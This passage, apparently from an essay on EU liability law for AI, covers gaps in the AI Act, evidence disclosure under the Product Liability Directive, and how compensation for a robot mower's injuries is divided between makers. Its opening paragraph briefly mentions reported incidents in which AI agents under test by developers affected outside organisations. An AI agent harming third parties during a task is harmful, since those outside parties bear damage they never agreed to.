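Some members of the European Parliament now want new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast with Jahangir (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The debate intensified after reported incidents involving outside organisations and agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

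The critics have a point about compensation. The AI Act allows regulators to fine a company, but the Munich court observed that it gives an injured party only a way to complain to the authorities. The Product Liability Directive doesn't protect businesses, and a developer can escape liability under it by proving that it never placed its product on the market or put it into service. A business harmed by an agent during a developer's internal test would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

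### Duty without evidence

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Ana Jankov, November 2026) argues that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has the legal duty to answer for an AI's decision, but that this organisation often lacks the technical evidence to explain it. Businesses that connect to an outside AI service often record its inputs and outputs, but they may not record the model's version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied to its output. If the supplier has since updated the model, the decision may be impossible to reconstruct.

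The Product Liability Directive partly solves this for injured people. Once the neighbour has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour only has to show that a defect was likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise.

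But a court can only order a defendant to disclose what it has. If the mower maker kept no record of which version of the model was running, disclosure won't produce one. The presumptions help the injured person, but not a mower maker that has paid compensation and wants to recover the money from the model maker. The company may have to compensate the injured person because it can't show that its mower was safe, and then fail to recover the money because it can't show that the model was defective.

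### Does joint liability make the division irrelevant?

The mower maker owes the neighbour the full €60,000 whether the model failed, the camera failed, or each component worked and only the combination was dangerous. Engineers would call the last case an interaction failure, but in this claim it is a defective product.

The division matters to the neighbour again if the mower maker is bankrupt, because the neighbour must then show that the model itself was defective. That may be impossible after an interaction failure. The division also matters if the faulty component was outside the mower maker's control, such as an app that the owner installed without the maker's consent.

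How the mower is divided into components still affects how much each firm ultimately pays. The Directive leaves the firms' shares to national law. Germany's product liability law has made them depend on the circumstances, especially on which party predominantly caused the damage. A judge applying this rule has to decide what the model did and what the rest of the mower did, and the firms will have good reason to propose different lists of components.

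The makers' shares of compensation also affect how many people get hurt. Suppose the mowers injure five people a year, with compensation of €60,000 each, and the model maker could halve the number of injuries by spending €50,000 a year on better training data. This would save €150,000 a year in compensation. If the model maker bears half of all compensation, it saves €75,000, so buying the data is worthwhile. If it bears a quarter, it saves only €37,500, which is less than the data costs. Dividing compensation equally between the model and the rest of the mower would give the model maker a half share, while dividing it equally among the model, camera, controller and brake would give it a quarter.

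The firms could solve this by bargaining. If the mower maker bears three-quarters of the cost, it would save €112,500, so it could pay for the data itself and still save money overall. But it would first have to learn that the training data contained too few people lying down, and the model maker may be the only one that knows this.
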